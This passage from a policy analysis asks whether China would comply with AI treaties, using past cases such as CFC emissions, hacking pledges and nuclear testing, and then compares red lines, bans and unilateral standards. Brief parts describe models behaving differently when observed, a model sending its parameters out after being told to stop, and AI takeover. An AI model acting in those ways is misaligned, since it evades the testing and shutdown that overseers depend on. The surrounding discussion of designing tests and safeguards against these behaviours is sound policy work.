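Later measurements of other gases are mixed. *Sustained Decline in CFC-12 Emissions from China* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used three Chinese monitoring stations and found that the country's CFC-12 emissions fell by 72% between 2016 and 2024. The findings on HFC-23 are more troubling. Chemical plants produce this powerful greenhouse gas as a by-product and must destroy it as far as practicable under the Kigali Amendment to the Protocol. China reported destroying 99.8% of it from 2018 onwards, but *Emissions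 of HFC-23 do not reflect commitments made under the Kigali Amendment* (Adam, Western and colleagues, 2024) found that eastern China alone emitted about 4,300 tonnes more in 2022 than Beijing reported for the whole country.

Adam and colleagues acknowledge that other industrial sources might explain part of the gap, but only a small part on current knowledge. Eastern China accounts for only about a third of the worldwide discrepancy. India reported no emissions from its plants, and no monitoring station is well placed to check. Still, good monitoring alone did not make China's reported emissions match those measured in the atmosphere.

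### Whether local officials would enforce an AI treaty

In the CFC-11 case, businesses broke the rules and some local officials helped them. Nothing in the investigations suggests that Beijing ordered the cheating. One critic expects businesses and local officials to do the same under *A Narrow Path*, ControlAI's treaty plan, which begins with a 20-year moratorium on the most powerful AI models. The critic was writing for a policy exercise that ControlAI co-hosted.

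*A Narrow Path* relies on national regulators with real independence from politicians, which the critic argues China does not have. Attempts at independent regulation of the power industry failed there in the early 2000s. In 2020 the securities regulator stopped the financial company Ant Group's share sale at the last minute, after its founder, Jack Ma, had annoyed the central authorities. A regulator this responsive to political leaders may also overlook violations by companies they favor.

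The critic also worries that city and provincial leaders, who advance their careers through growth and prestige, have reason to protect a successful AI company by delaying inspections or softening reports. During China's campaign against air pollution from 2013 to 2017, officials in Hebei and Shandong, the same two provinces that Rigby and colleagues identified, under-reported emissions and disabled monitors. Companies might also deceive honest regulators, for example by training several models, each just below the legal limit, and then merging them. The critic cites the online retailer Pinduoduo, whose apps exploited flaws in Android phones to collect users' data.

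This is a better objection than the general claim that China cheats, because it explains how a treaty could fail even if Xi sincerely agreed to it. However, some of the examples also count against the objection. The Ant Group case shows that the regulator lacks independence, but also that Beijing can halt one of the country's most valuable companies almost overnight when it wants to. The pollution figures improved once central inspectors bypassed the local authorities. China's civil nuclear industry, which the critic counts as a success, combines Party-led ministries with visits from the International Atomic Energy Agency.

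An illegal CFC-11 plant could fit in an idle workshop, and its customers were scattered among hundreds of foam makers. The largest AI projects need whole data centres, so a central inspector has far fewer places to watch. That advantage shrinks as developers learn to do more with less compute.

The critic does not conclude that a treaty with China is hopeless, and suggests that the United States and its companies may currently be the bigger obstacle. As remedies, the critic proposes central rather than independent enforcement, more international checking, and a role for the Party committees that already sit inside Chinese technology companies. Those committees would help only while Beijing itself wanted to comply. The critic worries that Beijing might stop wanting to once China could make its own advanced chips, much as North Korea stayed in the Non-Proliferation Treaty until it was close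 to having a bomb.

### The 2015 pledge on commercial hacking

In September 2015, Presidents Obama and Xi promised that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" the online theft of trade secrets for commercial advantage. The Council on Foreign Relations noted that the deal followed an American threat of sanctions and included working groups and a hotline. The promise was not legally binding, as Lawfare pointed out, and it did not cover ordinary spying.

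At first the results looked good. The security company FireEye counted more than 70 intrusions by suspected Chinese groups in April 2014 and fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016). American security executives and government advisers told Reuters that China seemed to be keeping its word, in a story Fortune published as *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016).

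But the decline had started in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge. FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016) lists several likely causes, including Xi's reorganisation of the armed forces, public exposure of Chinese hackers in 2013, and American indictments and sanctions. The pledge may have confirmed a change that pressure and Chinese politics had already produced.

China's compliance with the anti-hacking agreement did not last. In November 2018, Rob Joyce of the US National Security Agency said that China was "well beyond the bounds" of the agreement, though he added that the number of attacks had dropped dramatically. The South China Morning Post's *Is China violating anti-hacking agreement with the US?* reports both statements. By then the two countries were also fighting a trade war, and Beijing had less goodwill to protect.

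One explanation the Council on Foreign Relations considered is that Beijing always meant to continue and only wanted to stop getting caught. FireEye's figures cannot rule this out, because the company could count only the intrusions it detected. The agreement's wording also made violations harder to prove. An investigator had to show that hackers worked for the Chinese state and that they stole for commercial gain, not for national security. A red line that depends on someone's purpose would have the same weakness.

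### Agreements closer to national security

China signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996 but has never ratified it. The United States has not ratified it either, and the treaty is not in force, so no country can demand an on-site inspection. A worldwide network of seismic and other stations still monitors for nuclear tests. China has announced no test since July 1996.

In February 2026, however, an American official accused China of setting off a secret nuclear explosion in June 2020 and trying to muffle its signal. Beijing denied it. The organisation that runs the network said it had detected nothing consistent with a weapons test at the time of the alleged explosion. But its stations reliably detect only explosions equivalent to more than about 500 tonnes of TNT, so they could have missed a smaller one.

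Whatever happened in 2020, China's restraint has left it at a disadvantage. It hurried through a last series of nuclear tests before signing the test ban treaty, but had still carried out only 45 when it stopped, compared with more than 1,000 by the United States. Stopping then preserved the American advantage in test data. For three decades, China has accepted something like the permanent second place that Salib and Goldstein expect it to refuse in AI.

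The Chemical Weapons Convention has the strongest inspections of any treaty that campaigners cite. China joined in 1997 and has been inspected hundreds of times. The US government says it cannot certify that China fully complies, because of Chinese research on drugs and toxins that might have military uses. China has otherwise mostly done what the convention requires, but complying was easy because a nuclear power has little need for poison gas, and the convention obliges Japan to destroy the chemical weapons its army abandoned in China during the Second World War. Challenge inspections, which MIRI's draft also includes, are less useful than they look, since no member requested one in the convention's first 25 years.

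The Non-Proliferation Treaty is an even weaker test of China's compliance, because it lets China keep its nuclear weapons. China's main duty under the treaty is not to help other countries get them. In the mid-1990s, a few years after China joined, a Chinese state company sold Pakistan magnets for enriching uranium. Under American pressure, Beijing promised in 1996 not to assist nuclear facilities that lacked international safeguards.

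The South China Sea is the hardest case for campaigners. The Philippines brought a case against China under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, and in July 2016 an international tribunal ruled that China's claim to historic rights over most of the sea had no legal basis. China had ratified the convention but refused to take part in the case. It called the ruling null and void and kept its artificial islands and patrols. Satellite pictures clearly showed what China was doing, so verification was not the problem. Other great powers have behaved similarly, and the United States rejected a 1986 judgment of the International Court of Justice over Nicaragua. But that comparison leaves open what would happen if inspectors caught China breaking an AI treaty.

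| Case | Could outsiders check? | Cost of obeying | Core security? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFC-11 | Yes, from air samples abroad | Low | No | Companies cheated; emissions fell after exposure |
| HFC-23 | Partly, by the same method | Fairly low | No | Emissions remain well above Beijing's reports |
| Commercial hacking | Poorly | Moderate | Partly | Detected intrusions fell, then accusations resumed |
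| Nuclear testing | Yes, except for small explosions | Fairly high | Yes | No announced test since 1996; one disputed accusation |
| Chemical weapons | Yes, by inspection | Low | Hardly | Mostly kept, with American doubts about research |
| South China Sea ruling | Yes, openly | High | Yes | China refused to comply |
| Soviet biological weapons | No | High, in Moscow's view | Yes | Secret cheating for almost 20 years |

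Seven cases are too few to establish a firm rule, and the estimates of how much each demanded of China are rough. The two most useful for AI are probably nuclear testing and the South China Sea, because both demanded a lot of China and affected its core security. China had much more reason to accept the first. Under the test ban its rivals gave up the same activity, whereas the tribunal asked China to abandon its claims and offered nothing in return. A halt on superintelligence would be more like the test ban if it were mutual, but more like the tribunal's ruling if only China had to stop or if Beijing believed that the Americans were continuing in secret.

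### How far the precedents carry over to AI

Bourgon concedes that nuclear weapons are an imperfect comparison. The destruction of two cities showed everyone the danger at the outset, while there is no superintelligence yet for people to see and fear. Governments also gave up less by controlling atomic technology, which offered few economic benefits apart from nuclear power. But Bourgon thinks a very large data centre is easier to stop than a uranium plant, because uranium is "just rocks in the ground", while only a handful of companies make advanced chips and the machines that produce them.

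The most important difference between ozone and AI agreements is how much cheating they can survive. Ozone damage builds up gradually and roughly in proportion to the gas released, so scientists could take five years to report the CFC-11 problem, and another year to locate much of it, and still be in time. If a secret AI project needed only months to build a system that nobody could control, monitoring that slow would detect it too late to prevent a disaster that could kill everyone.

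A treaty to prevent superintelligence would need a much higher standard of compliance than most treaties. Suppose that each year there is a 2% chance of a violation that is both undetected and large enough to produce superintelligence. Over the 20 years of ControlAI's proposed moratorium, the chance of at least one such violation is about 33%. With a yearly risk of 0.5%, it is about 10%. One serious violation in 50 years would be an admirable record for most treaties, but here it might be a catastrophe. A government should still compare these figures with the risk of having no treaty, which could easily be higher.

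The total risk also depends on how long the agreement lasts. At 2% a year, it would be about 18% over ten years and about 64% over 50. Bourgon does not expect a halt to work for 50 years, since better algorithms will keep reducing the compute that a violator needs. He describes it as a stopgap of perhaps 10 or 20 years, which is at the short end of the range in MIRI's own draft.

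## Choosing between narrow red lines and a ban on superintelligence

Unlike a ban on superintelligence, a treaty against AI systems that pose as people could survive some cheating, because each breach would do limited harm. What a treaty prohibits therefore determines how reliably China would have to comply, as well as how much it would give up by signing.

### Asking for the least that rivals accept

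The organisers of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* call red lines "the lowest common denominator on which states can agree". They would begin with dangers that no government wants. A group of willing states could endorse a few initial lines, and a UN resolution or a ministerial statement could then open negotiations on a binding treaty. This approach answers the objection about China fairly well, because a government gives up less when it signs an agreement that matches what it already says in public.

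Some of the organisers' examples limit how people may use AI. Governments might forbid giving AI the authority to launch nuclear weapons, using it for mass surveillance, building weapons that kill without meaningful human control, or deploying AI systems that hide from users that they are not human. A red line on impersonation would let a company build a system that sounds like a person, as long as it did not deceive anyone about what it is. Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* reports that China recently updated its generative AI rules to cover "anthropomorphic" AI, so it would probably have little to change at home to comply with that line.

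Other examples limit what the system itself may do, even if its user asks for it. The organisers suggest forbidding systems that copy themselves, that nobody can switch off, or that help people make weapons of mass destruction. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, compares such limits to the safeguards that prevent nuclear meltdowns. Developers would have to show in advance that a system complies, because a fine is no use once people have permanently lost control.

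The difference matters for China. Limits on behaviour fall mainly on AI laboratories, which Beijing is used to regulating, but it would have to enforce many limits on use against its own army, police and intelligence services.

### Why some campaigners want one broad ban

The Future of Life Institute, ControlAI and MIRI want governments to ban superintelligence itself. Banning a list of specific acts might not be enough, because an AI system could take over without copying itself, deceiving anyone or resisting shutdown, as the loyal staff do in Anthony Aguirre's story of the slow chief executive. The off switch would still work, but a government that relied on the system for its economy and defence might not dare to use it.

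Limits on behaviour also depend on tests, and a capable system might behave well only while being tested. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* reports that experts at a London workshop in December 2025 said advanced models had already acted differently when they detected that people were observing them. MIRI's draft avoids relying on such tests by limiting training compute.

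A broad ban would require much more of China than narrow red lines would. Alibaba would have to abandon its published roadmap, and Beijing would have to believe that no American laboratory was continuing in secret. Some people who fear superintelligence have therefore preferred narrower limits. *Rethinking the Redlines Against AI Existential Risks*, by Zeng, Guan and colleagues, repeats the argument that proposals to give up a technology altogether are "historically unfeasible", while specific red lines can guide prevention. But the two strategies compete more for diplomats' attention than for supporters. Yi Zeng, the paper's first author, also backs the Statement on Superintelligence, and Max Tegmark, whose institute launched that statement, signed the Global Call.

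### Five limits compared

The entries below are judgements about what each limit would mean for China if a treaty made it binding.

| Proposed limit | Does Beijing accept it in words? | What would Beijing give up? | Could an outsider detect a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI control over nuclear launch | Yes, since 2024 | Almost nothing | Hardly, because command systems are secret |
| No AI posing as a person | Partly, through rules for its own companies | Little at home, but possibly covert influence campaigns abroad | Often in public products, rarely in covert campaigns |
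| No mass surveillance or social scoring | Yes, in a non-binding UNESCO text | A great deal of police power | Partly: cameras are visible, but the analysis is not |
| No self-copying or self-improvement without human approval | Partly: official documents warn of the danger | Little if a signature counts as approval, much if it does not | Poorly inside a laboratory, better if copies escape |
| No superintelligence | No, though some leading scientists do | Its companies' largest ambitions and a possible military advantage | Perhaps, by monitoring chips and data centres |

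No limit in the table is at once easy for Beijing to accept, easy to check and sufficient to prevent loss of control. The red line against delegating nuclear decisions to AI is the clearest example of a rule that everyone accepts because it requires no one to change what they do. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* points out that China's "Chairman Responsibility System" already builds a leader's reluctance to delegate such decisions into the command structure.

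An article in War on the Rocks adds that keeping AI from taking independent control of nuclear weapons "does little to reduce the real risks" of an unintended launch, because a person can still act on a machine's errors. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* explains that people often confuse the president's authority over nuclear operations with the wider network that includes communications. A red line that covers only that authority leaves most of the network open to AI. A wider line would cover more of the danger, but *AI, NC3 and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2025) points out that both governments are opaque about how they use AI in that network.

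Still, a limit that a country loses nothing by keeping is easier to defend against the charge that China would cheat. The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP, 2026) claims that Beijing favours AI arms control because it intends to cheat, knowing that American law will make Americans obey. That objection has little force against the nuclear line, because the United States would want a person in charge of its nuclear weapons even if China put a machine in charge of its own. It is much more serious for limits on self-improvement or hacking, where the side that cheated could gain an advantage.

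A ban on mass surveillance has almost the opposite problem. All 193 UNESCO members, including China, adopted a recommendation in 2021 against using AI for mass surveillance or social scoring. But China runs a vast police surveillance network, and it would probably see an enforceable ban with foreign inspectors as an attack on Party rule. Participants in the London workshop discussed going further by forbidding the use of AI to monitor people for their political beliefs. The Future Society concedes in its account that limits based on human rights have less reach in a world that includes non-democratic states.

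If negotiators put a surveillance clause in the same treaty as limits on loss of control, Beijing could reject both and accuse the West of using safety as an excuse to interfere. Beijing responded angrily when Dario Amodei combined a proposal to slow down with an attack on the Communist Party, which suggests this is a real danger. The red-lines organisers say the same six subjects came up in all their workshops: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, offensive hacking, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and children's safety. Surveillance is not among them, so the organisers could reasonably leave it to a separate agreement among willing countries. The head of Reporters Without Borders, who signed the Call, might object that this abandons the people most in need of protection.

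### Turning a ban on self-replication into a test

The organisers' line on self-replication comes from a meeting of Chinese and Western scientists in Beijing in March 2024. The meeting belonged to a series called the International Dialogues on AI Safety, or IDAIS. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposes five limits, under which AI systems should not:

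- copy or improve themselves without human approval and assistance
- unduly increase their own power and influence
- substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction
- carry out cyberattacks on their own that cause serious harm
- consistently mislead their designers or regulators about whether they might cross the other lines.

The scientists also wanted governments to register large training runs and to make access to world markets depend on an international audit of each country's rules. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* says that senior Chinese officials "expressed enthusiasm" when the scientists presented the red lines to them, though expressing enthusiasm did not require the officials to commit to anything.

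The Beijing wording is stricter than the version the Global Call's organisers now use. The scientists required "explicit human approval and assistance", while the organisers require only "explicit human authorization" and limit the rule to systems that can "significantly" improve themselves. Zhipu's planned self-training model could satisfy the organisers' version with a manager's approval, but would probably break the scientists' version if no person had assisted.

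The OECD article recommends making a red line testable by describing one clearly acceptable case and one clearly unacceptable case, then using examples to narrow the grey area between them. It is clearly acceptable for an engineer to copy a model to a second server as a backup, but clearly unacceptable for a model to send its parameters to an outside computer and start running there after its operators have told it to stop.

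An inspector could turn this into an experiment by placing a model in a sealed network, with access to its own parameters and to spare computers, and giving it tasks that would be easier with a second copy. The model would fail if a working copy started on any machine without a person's recorded approval. This is much easier to judge than whether a system has "unduly" increased its influence. Even so, several ordinary activities fall into the grey area:

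- **Automatic copying:** A cloud service starts extra copies of a model when demand rises. A person approved the policy, but not each copy.
- **Delegation:** An AI agent assigns part of its work to other agents that run on the same model. It has multiplied itself in one sense, although it has not moved its parameters anywhere.
- **Successors:** AI systems write the code and run the experiments for a new model, while people choose the goals and approve the budget.

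The last case matters most, because the Beijing statement also covers "creating new AI systems of similar or greater abilities". Participants in the London workshop noted that AI systems already help to train and improve other AI systems, and that improvement is continuous, so any threshold looks arbitrary. Some discussed forbidding models to update their own parameters while in use, which would be easier to define but would not cover a model that designs a better successor.

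Requiring human approval for each step doesn't solve the problem either. If AI systems propose 1,000 changes a day, one reviewer working eight hours has about 29 seconds for each. Zeng and colleagues criticise the Beijing lines as "somewhat ad hoc", without a theory to explain and justify them. Negotiators therefore have no agreed principle for deciding how much human involvement is enough.

Even if a red line is clearly defined, compliance is hard to prove. If a model passes 300 trials without copying itself, an inspector can be about 95% confident that it would copy itself in fewer than 1% of similar cases. Over a million such tasks a day, that could still mean almost 10,000 violations. To lower the limit to one in a million, the inspector would need about three million clean trials, and hostile users would still search for prompts that the trials had missed. The OECD article concludes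 that developers of many current language models probably cannot prove that their systems will stay within such red lines.

A strict regulator would then have to stop those developers from building more capable models. Stuart Russell accepted this at the launch of the Global Call, saying that companies "can comply by not building AGI until they know how to make it safe", according to The Verge Today. A narrow red line with a demanding standard of proof could therefore require almost as much of China as a broad ban. A red line with a lenient standard would be easy to sign but might change very little, so campaigners need to settle the standard before counting Beijing's agreement as a success.

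### Cooperation without a grand bargain

Scott Singer, who co-directs the Carnegie Endowment's work on Chinese AI, thinks the American debate is stuck between people who want full treaties and people who expect nothing from dialogue. *The U.S. and China Don't Need an AI Grand Bargain* (Singer, 2026) recommends a series of smaller measures to prevent extreme risks, manage crises and develop verification tools. Each agreement would help build the understanding needed for a more ambitious one.

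Singer's proposals start from the practical obstacle that neither country can yet confidently tell whether a model is safe. American and Chinese specialists could compare how they organise tests and keep models inside test environments, without revealing the exact methods they use to provoke dangerous behaviour. They could also discuss how to decide who gets access to a model like Anthropic's Mythos. These exchanges would help both countries even if they never signed a treaty.

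Two security experts, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University, made more specific proposals the same month. Both take part in an unofficial dialogue that Brookings and Tsinghua University have run since 2019. Baptista and Chen (2026) report in *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* that Sisson wants to let only humans start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang would ban autonomous AI attacks on nuclear command systems and add protections for energy, finance and healthcare.

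Jiang also wants both countries to define "meaningful human control", so they can't use the same phrase to justify different amounts of machine autonomy. This is a sensible precaution. China's defence ministry said in March 2026 that all relevant weapon systems must stay under human control, according to Xinhua's *'Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications'* (2026). But SIPRI's *Artificial intelligence and international security* reports that governments still disagree about which autonomous weapons to prohibit.

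Neither government has publicly endorsed the experts' proposals. Even if they did, a country under attack could not easily tell whether a person or a machine had started the attack. Compliance with a ban on all cyberattacks against nuclear command systems would be easier to judge, because the victim would not have to prove who gave the order. But both militaries would have to give up an option that Sisson's version lets them keep.

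Jiang's proposed military hotline for AI incidents has a different weakness, which is that China might not answer until after an automated exchange of cyberattacks had ended. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University notes that Chinese officials refused American calls during the 2023 spy balloon incident and may wait days for the leadership to decide on a response.

### Whether small steps would come in time

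Most campaigners do not object to these measures, but they worry that AI will advance faster than diplomacy. The Global Call's organisers warn that waiting could leave fewer technical and political options for effective action. They cite expert forecasts with a median date of 2027 for AI that can copy itself and spread across the internet.

Progress so far has been worryingly slow. It took 22 months to get from the nuclear understanding in Lima to the incident channel announced in Washington. Lonergan (2026) points out in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* that the channel doesn't restrain either country's AI development and includes no verification. If reaching a verified halt took four more steps of the same length, the halt would begin in early 2034.

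Nuclear testing offers a precedent for both sides of this argument. In 1963, less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They left out underground tests, partly because they could not agree on inspections. The agreement shows that a frightening event can speed up diplomacy, and that rivals can start by banning what they are able to check. But a treaty banning all tests did not open for signature for another 33 years, and the United States carried out most of its tests in that time.

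The delay does not prove that asking for a complete ban in 1963 would have worked better. MIRI's researchers say that the political will for their treaty is missing, so a quick halt is not an option today. The more useful question for campaigners is whether a small agreement would make a larger one easier to reach. Joint work on verification probably would, because any serious treaty needs verification. A vague promise of human control might make a larger agreement harder if governments used it to claim that they had dealt with the problem.

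Singer shares part of this concern. He warns that if the two countries focus only on what they can agree today, they could lock themselves into rules that become obsolete. One remedy is to write the later steps into the first agreement. The London workshop discussed capability milestones that would automatically bring in stricter limits, up to a complete stop. The South China Morning Post reports that the head of the UN's disarmament research institute has suggested a moratorium on crossing critical technical thresholds, which scientists would define. Beijing might find it easier to accept a limit on something its companies cannot yet build than to shut down work already under way. However, scientists from both countries would have to agree on the thresholds before either side came close to crossing them, and the grey areas around self-improvement show how difficult that would be.

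## Whether Western countries should prohibit first, without China

Agreeing on thresholds with Chinese scientists could take years, and some campaigners would rather not wait. A country can enact a domestic prohibition whether or not others do the same, so Beijing cannot block it by refusing to sign a treaty. But this approach is open to the critics' strongest argument, which is that a country that stops alone may give its rival the lead and get nothing in return.

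How much of an advantage Western countries would give China by acting first depends on what they restrict. The proposals range from a complete halt in AI research to safety rules that might add 1% or 2% to the cost of training a model. People who cite China as a reason to do nothing often treat these proposals as the same.

### Standards that each country adopts for its own sake

Max Tegmark's version of the argument requires the least trust in China. In *The Hopium Wars*, he points out that the United States, China and nearly every other country adopted safety standards for other products out of self-interest, "not as a favor to other nations". American regulators, for example, keep untested drugs off the market without first checking whether China will do the same.

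Tegmark would treat AI the same way. Companies could sell "tool AI", by which he means controllable AI that helps people with specific goals, once it met national standards. These would be light for harmless products and strict for dangerous ones. AGI would stay off the market until a developer could show how to control it, and for the riskiest systems the standards would cover development as well as sale. He expects international rules to come later, as they did for drugs and aircraft, because regulators like to exchange information and companies want approval at home to count abroad. Once the US and China both had standards, they could press other countries to adopt them too.

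The comparison with drugs does not hold for dangers from abroad. If China approves a dangerous drug, most of the victims are Chinese, and American standards still protect Americans. American AI standards would protect nobody if a Chinese company lost control of a superintelligence, although self-interest is still a good enough reason to adopt them.

Dean Ball, who fears that a worldwide ban would need an enforcer with unchecked power, debated Tegmark in late 2025. Most of his objections in the transcript, The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*, have little to do with China. A law has to define what it bans, and Ball thinks any definition of superintelligence would also cover systems people want, such as one that solved most of mathematics and sped up science. He said that in practice legislators would pick a model two generations ahead and declare it too frightening. He also argued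 that researchers cannot find out whether such a system is safe without building at least part of it, so governments would have to license a chosen group to do so, and that group would have a monopoly.

Tegmark replied that the law needs no definition of superintelligence. The law would list the harms that society will not accept, such as teaching terrorists to make bioweapons, and a company would have to satisfy independent experts that its system was unlikely to cause them. He compared this with nuclear power. Before a company starts building a reactor, it must calculate that the risk of a meltdown is below one in 10,000 years, but it can choose its own design.

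Ball doubted that the method would transfer to AI. Aviation regulators check many specific claims about parts and procedures, rather than asking a manufacturer to prove that its plane will never crash. Nobody knows what the equivalent claims would be for a system that can do almost anything. Ball also expected threatened industries to use a licensing body to keep AI out.

Tegmark's answer avoids the problem of definition. But a strict standard of proof, like narrow red lines, would amount to a ban for now, so the China objection would apply to his standards too.

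Tegmark answers that objection by saying there are two races. The first is between countries competing for economic, technological and military dominance, which they win by building powerful tools they can control. The second is the suicide race between companies to build superintelligence. A country could leave the second race and still compete for dominance. Tegmark is confident that the Chinese Communist Party would never let a company build something that could overthrow it. He cites a story he heard from Elon Musk, who warned Chinese officials in spring 2023 that a superintelligence would end up running China. Tegmark says China's first AI regulations followed within about a month. The story is weak evidence, because Chinese regulators had already issued rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes.

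The two races are also harder to separate than Tegmark suggests. An AI agent that writes excellent software is a useful tool, but it can also help to design the next AI model. A country that wanted to stay well clear of superintelligence would have to limit some of the tools that bring economic and military strength, and could lose the lead as a result.

Ball called Chinese technological dominance "a bad scenario", but not his nightmare. He is more afraid of a society in which a few people control AI and everyone else has little power, and he thinks a licensing regime would make that more likely. Evidence about Beijing would therefore do little to change his mind.

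### Two national decisions before a treaty

Anthony Aguirre argues in *How to not build AGI* that at least the United States and China "must independently decide" not to build superintelligence. A treaty would come afterwards, and would only have to assure each country that the others have not changed their minds.

This fits the earlier payoff example, in which two governments that both consider the danger great still need to trust each other before they hold back. It also shows that campaigners should try to convince officials in Beijing that superintelligence would take power away from them. Aguirre admits in a note that spreading this belief will take either intense advocacy or "a pretty significant AI-caused disaster".

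Aguirre does not expect a national ban to be enough, because a company can usually avoid a local prohibition by moving. But he says a country could start with several measures at home. Governments would cap the compute behind any AI model's output at 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP and limit how fast the model runs. Until regulators were ready, courts could discourage the most dangerous projects through liability. A developer whose system combined high intelligence, generality and autonomy would be strictly liable for any harm it caused, and in some cases its executives would be personally liable under criminal law. Developers of weaker, narrower or more passive systems would face ordinary liability.

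Aguirre hopes that companies would then choose not to build AGI until they could make it controllable. The threat of liability might deter an American company with assets to lose, but it would have much less effect on a Chinese laboratory with no American business, and none on a military project. Liability also comes too late for the worst cases, as Ball conceded in his debate with Tegmark, because the damages could exceed everything the company owns.

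The difficulty with Aguirre's sequence is that the two decisions may come years apart. Chinese companies openly plan to build superintelligence, and their government has not told them to stop. If the United States decided first, it would have to either hold back alone or suspend its decision until China made the same one.

### ControlAI's line between superintelligence and its precursors

Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour of ControlAI "believe that it is good for countries to ban ASI unilaterally," but they would not accept unilateral limits on its precursors. They argue that an uncontrollable system could stage a coup against the government of the country that built it, so a country loses nothing worth having by forbidding one. But a country that limited ASI precursors on its own would also lose their other uses, and would be taking a "leap of faith" that others would follow.

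They apply this to the proposed moratorium on new American data centres. Senator Bernie Sanders called for one in December 2025, and he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill for it in March 2026. Supporters want time for Congress to protect workers and the public, and many also worry about electricity bills, water and pollution. They don't all share ControlAI's fear of extinction, and some would want the moratorium even if superintelligence were impossible.

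Leahy and Alfour think a moratorium would weaken the United States without preventing superintelligence. Companies could keep using their existing data centres, build new ones in countries such as the United Arab Emirates, or spend the money on better algorithms. GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, may have cost about $43,000 to train, but an equivalent model now costs about $73, and this reduction did not require a larger data centre.

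These are good reasons to doubt that a building ban would be enough. But the argument about algorithms also applies to any treaty that limits compute, including ControlAI's own plans to regulate precursors internationally. A supporter of the moratorium could reply that it would at least slow the largest projects, and that China could use satellite pictures to confirm that it was being followed. A law that banned only superintelligence would be much harder for an outsider to check.

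ControlAI's distinction has another weakness. Superintelligence does not exist yet, so a country gives up very little by banning it today, and Beijing would learn very little about American intentions from such a ban. A country would start to give something up when a company came close to building superintelligence, but the company's latest model might still legally count as a precursor at that point. The ban may therefore apply too late unless it also limits the last few steps before superintelligence, but Leahy and Alfour call limits of that kind disarmament when a country adopts them alone.

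Nathan Labenz, who hosts The Cognitive Revolution and signed the superintelligence statement, rejects the idea that basic regulation means conceding the race to China. But he admits that a unilateral ban poses competitive risks "that aren't easily hand-waved away".

### How far ahead the United States is

The size of the American lead roughly limits how long the United States could stop alone without falling behind. The most recent measurement, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), counts the days open-weight models took to match scores that proprietary models had already reached. On 3 December 2026, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the proprietary frontier, and Amazon's Ergo, an American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

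Other estimates are somewhat longer. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the gap between open and closed models at about 4.4 months in September, based on the length of tasks they can complete. In October the research group Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. Dario Amodei wrote in November that American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

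None of these figures directly measures the gap between the two countries. Raschka's comparison leaves out the stronger models that American companies keep private, so it may understate their lead. It also leaves out China's proprietary models, and Anthropic's *2028* (2026) observes that Chinese laboratories increasingly keep their best work private, which would make the real gap smaller. Chinese companies have also copied American models through distillation, so a company that is only three months behind could progress much more slowly if it had no one to copy.

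Even with these doubts, a country acting alone could not keep its lead through a decades-long halt like MIRI's, since no estimate of the lead is longer than a year. Whether it could do so through a short pause depends on which estimate is right. A six-month pause would be twice as long as the lead Raschka measured, but half as long as Amodei's upper figure.

### What different kinds of restraint cost

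Most safety rules would use up much less of the lead over China than a pause would. In Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, Scott Alexander examined the cost of the main American AI safety bills of 2025, which required the largest companies to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers, and test whether their models could help with mass-casualty attacks. He estimated that a company might spend $25 million on the tests, about a thousandth of the cost of training a future model. People at AI companies told him that delays and complexity would bring the total closer to 1%. Outside audits and chips that report their location might add another 1%.

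Alexander put the American advantage in compute at about ten to one, so a 2% increase in costs would reduce it to about 9.8 to one. He estimated that a tenfold advantage amounts to a lead of one to two years. At that rate, a 2% increase would shorten the American lead by three to six days. If he has underestimated the increase by a factor of ten, the loss would be one to two months, which is not trivial against a lead of 93 days.

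Export policy affects the American lead far more than safety rules do. Alexander cites a projection that selling advanced chips to China could cut the American advantage to about two to one. On the same conversion, a fall from ten to one to two to one would shorten the American lead by between eight and 17 months. He finds it odd that some of the loudest opponents of safety rules also support these sales. A critic who opposes both is at least consistent, but on these numbers should spend nearly all their time opposing the sales.

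Anthropic's recent decision to postpone training its next model is a small real example. Its CEO, Amodei, disclosed the delay on 30 November 2026, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. According to the passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Anthropic moved the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. It wanted at least six weeks to protect the model's parameters from theft and improve its alignment. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision and called the delay "very substantial" in such a close race.

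The AI Futures Project, which models how quickly AI might advance, thinks Anthropic's six-week delay will make very little difference. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that the delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, although the group suspects that its model slightly underestimates the effect. Anthropic's researchers can keep improving their methods while they wait, and other companies have not stopped. A reader of StanislavKrym's post replied that Anthropic is giving up more than the six weeks, because it is also moving many researchers from capabilities to safety.

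Anthropic is also trying out a waiting period. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model to help develop better ones. Amodei proposes that the law require 60 to 90 days. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested both lengths in the AI Futures Project's model. A waiting period has a limited effect because researchers carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

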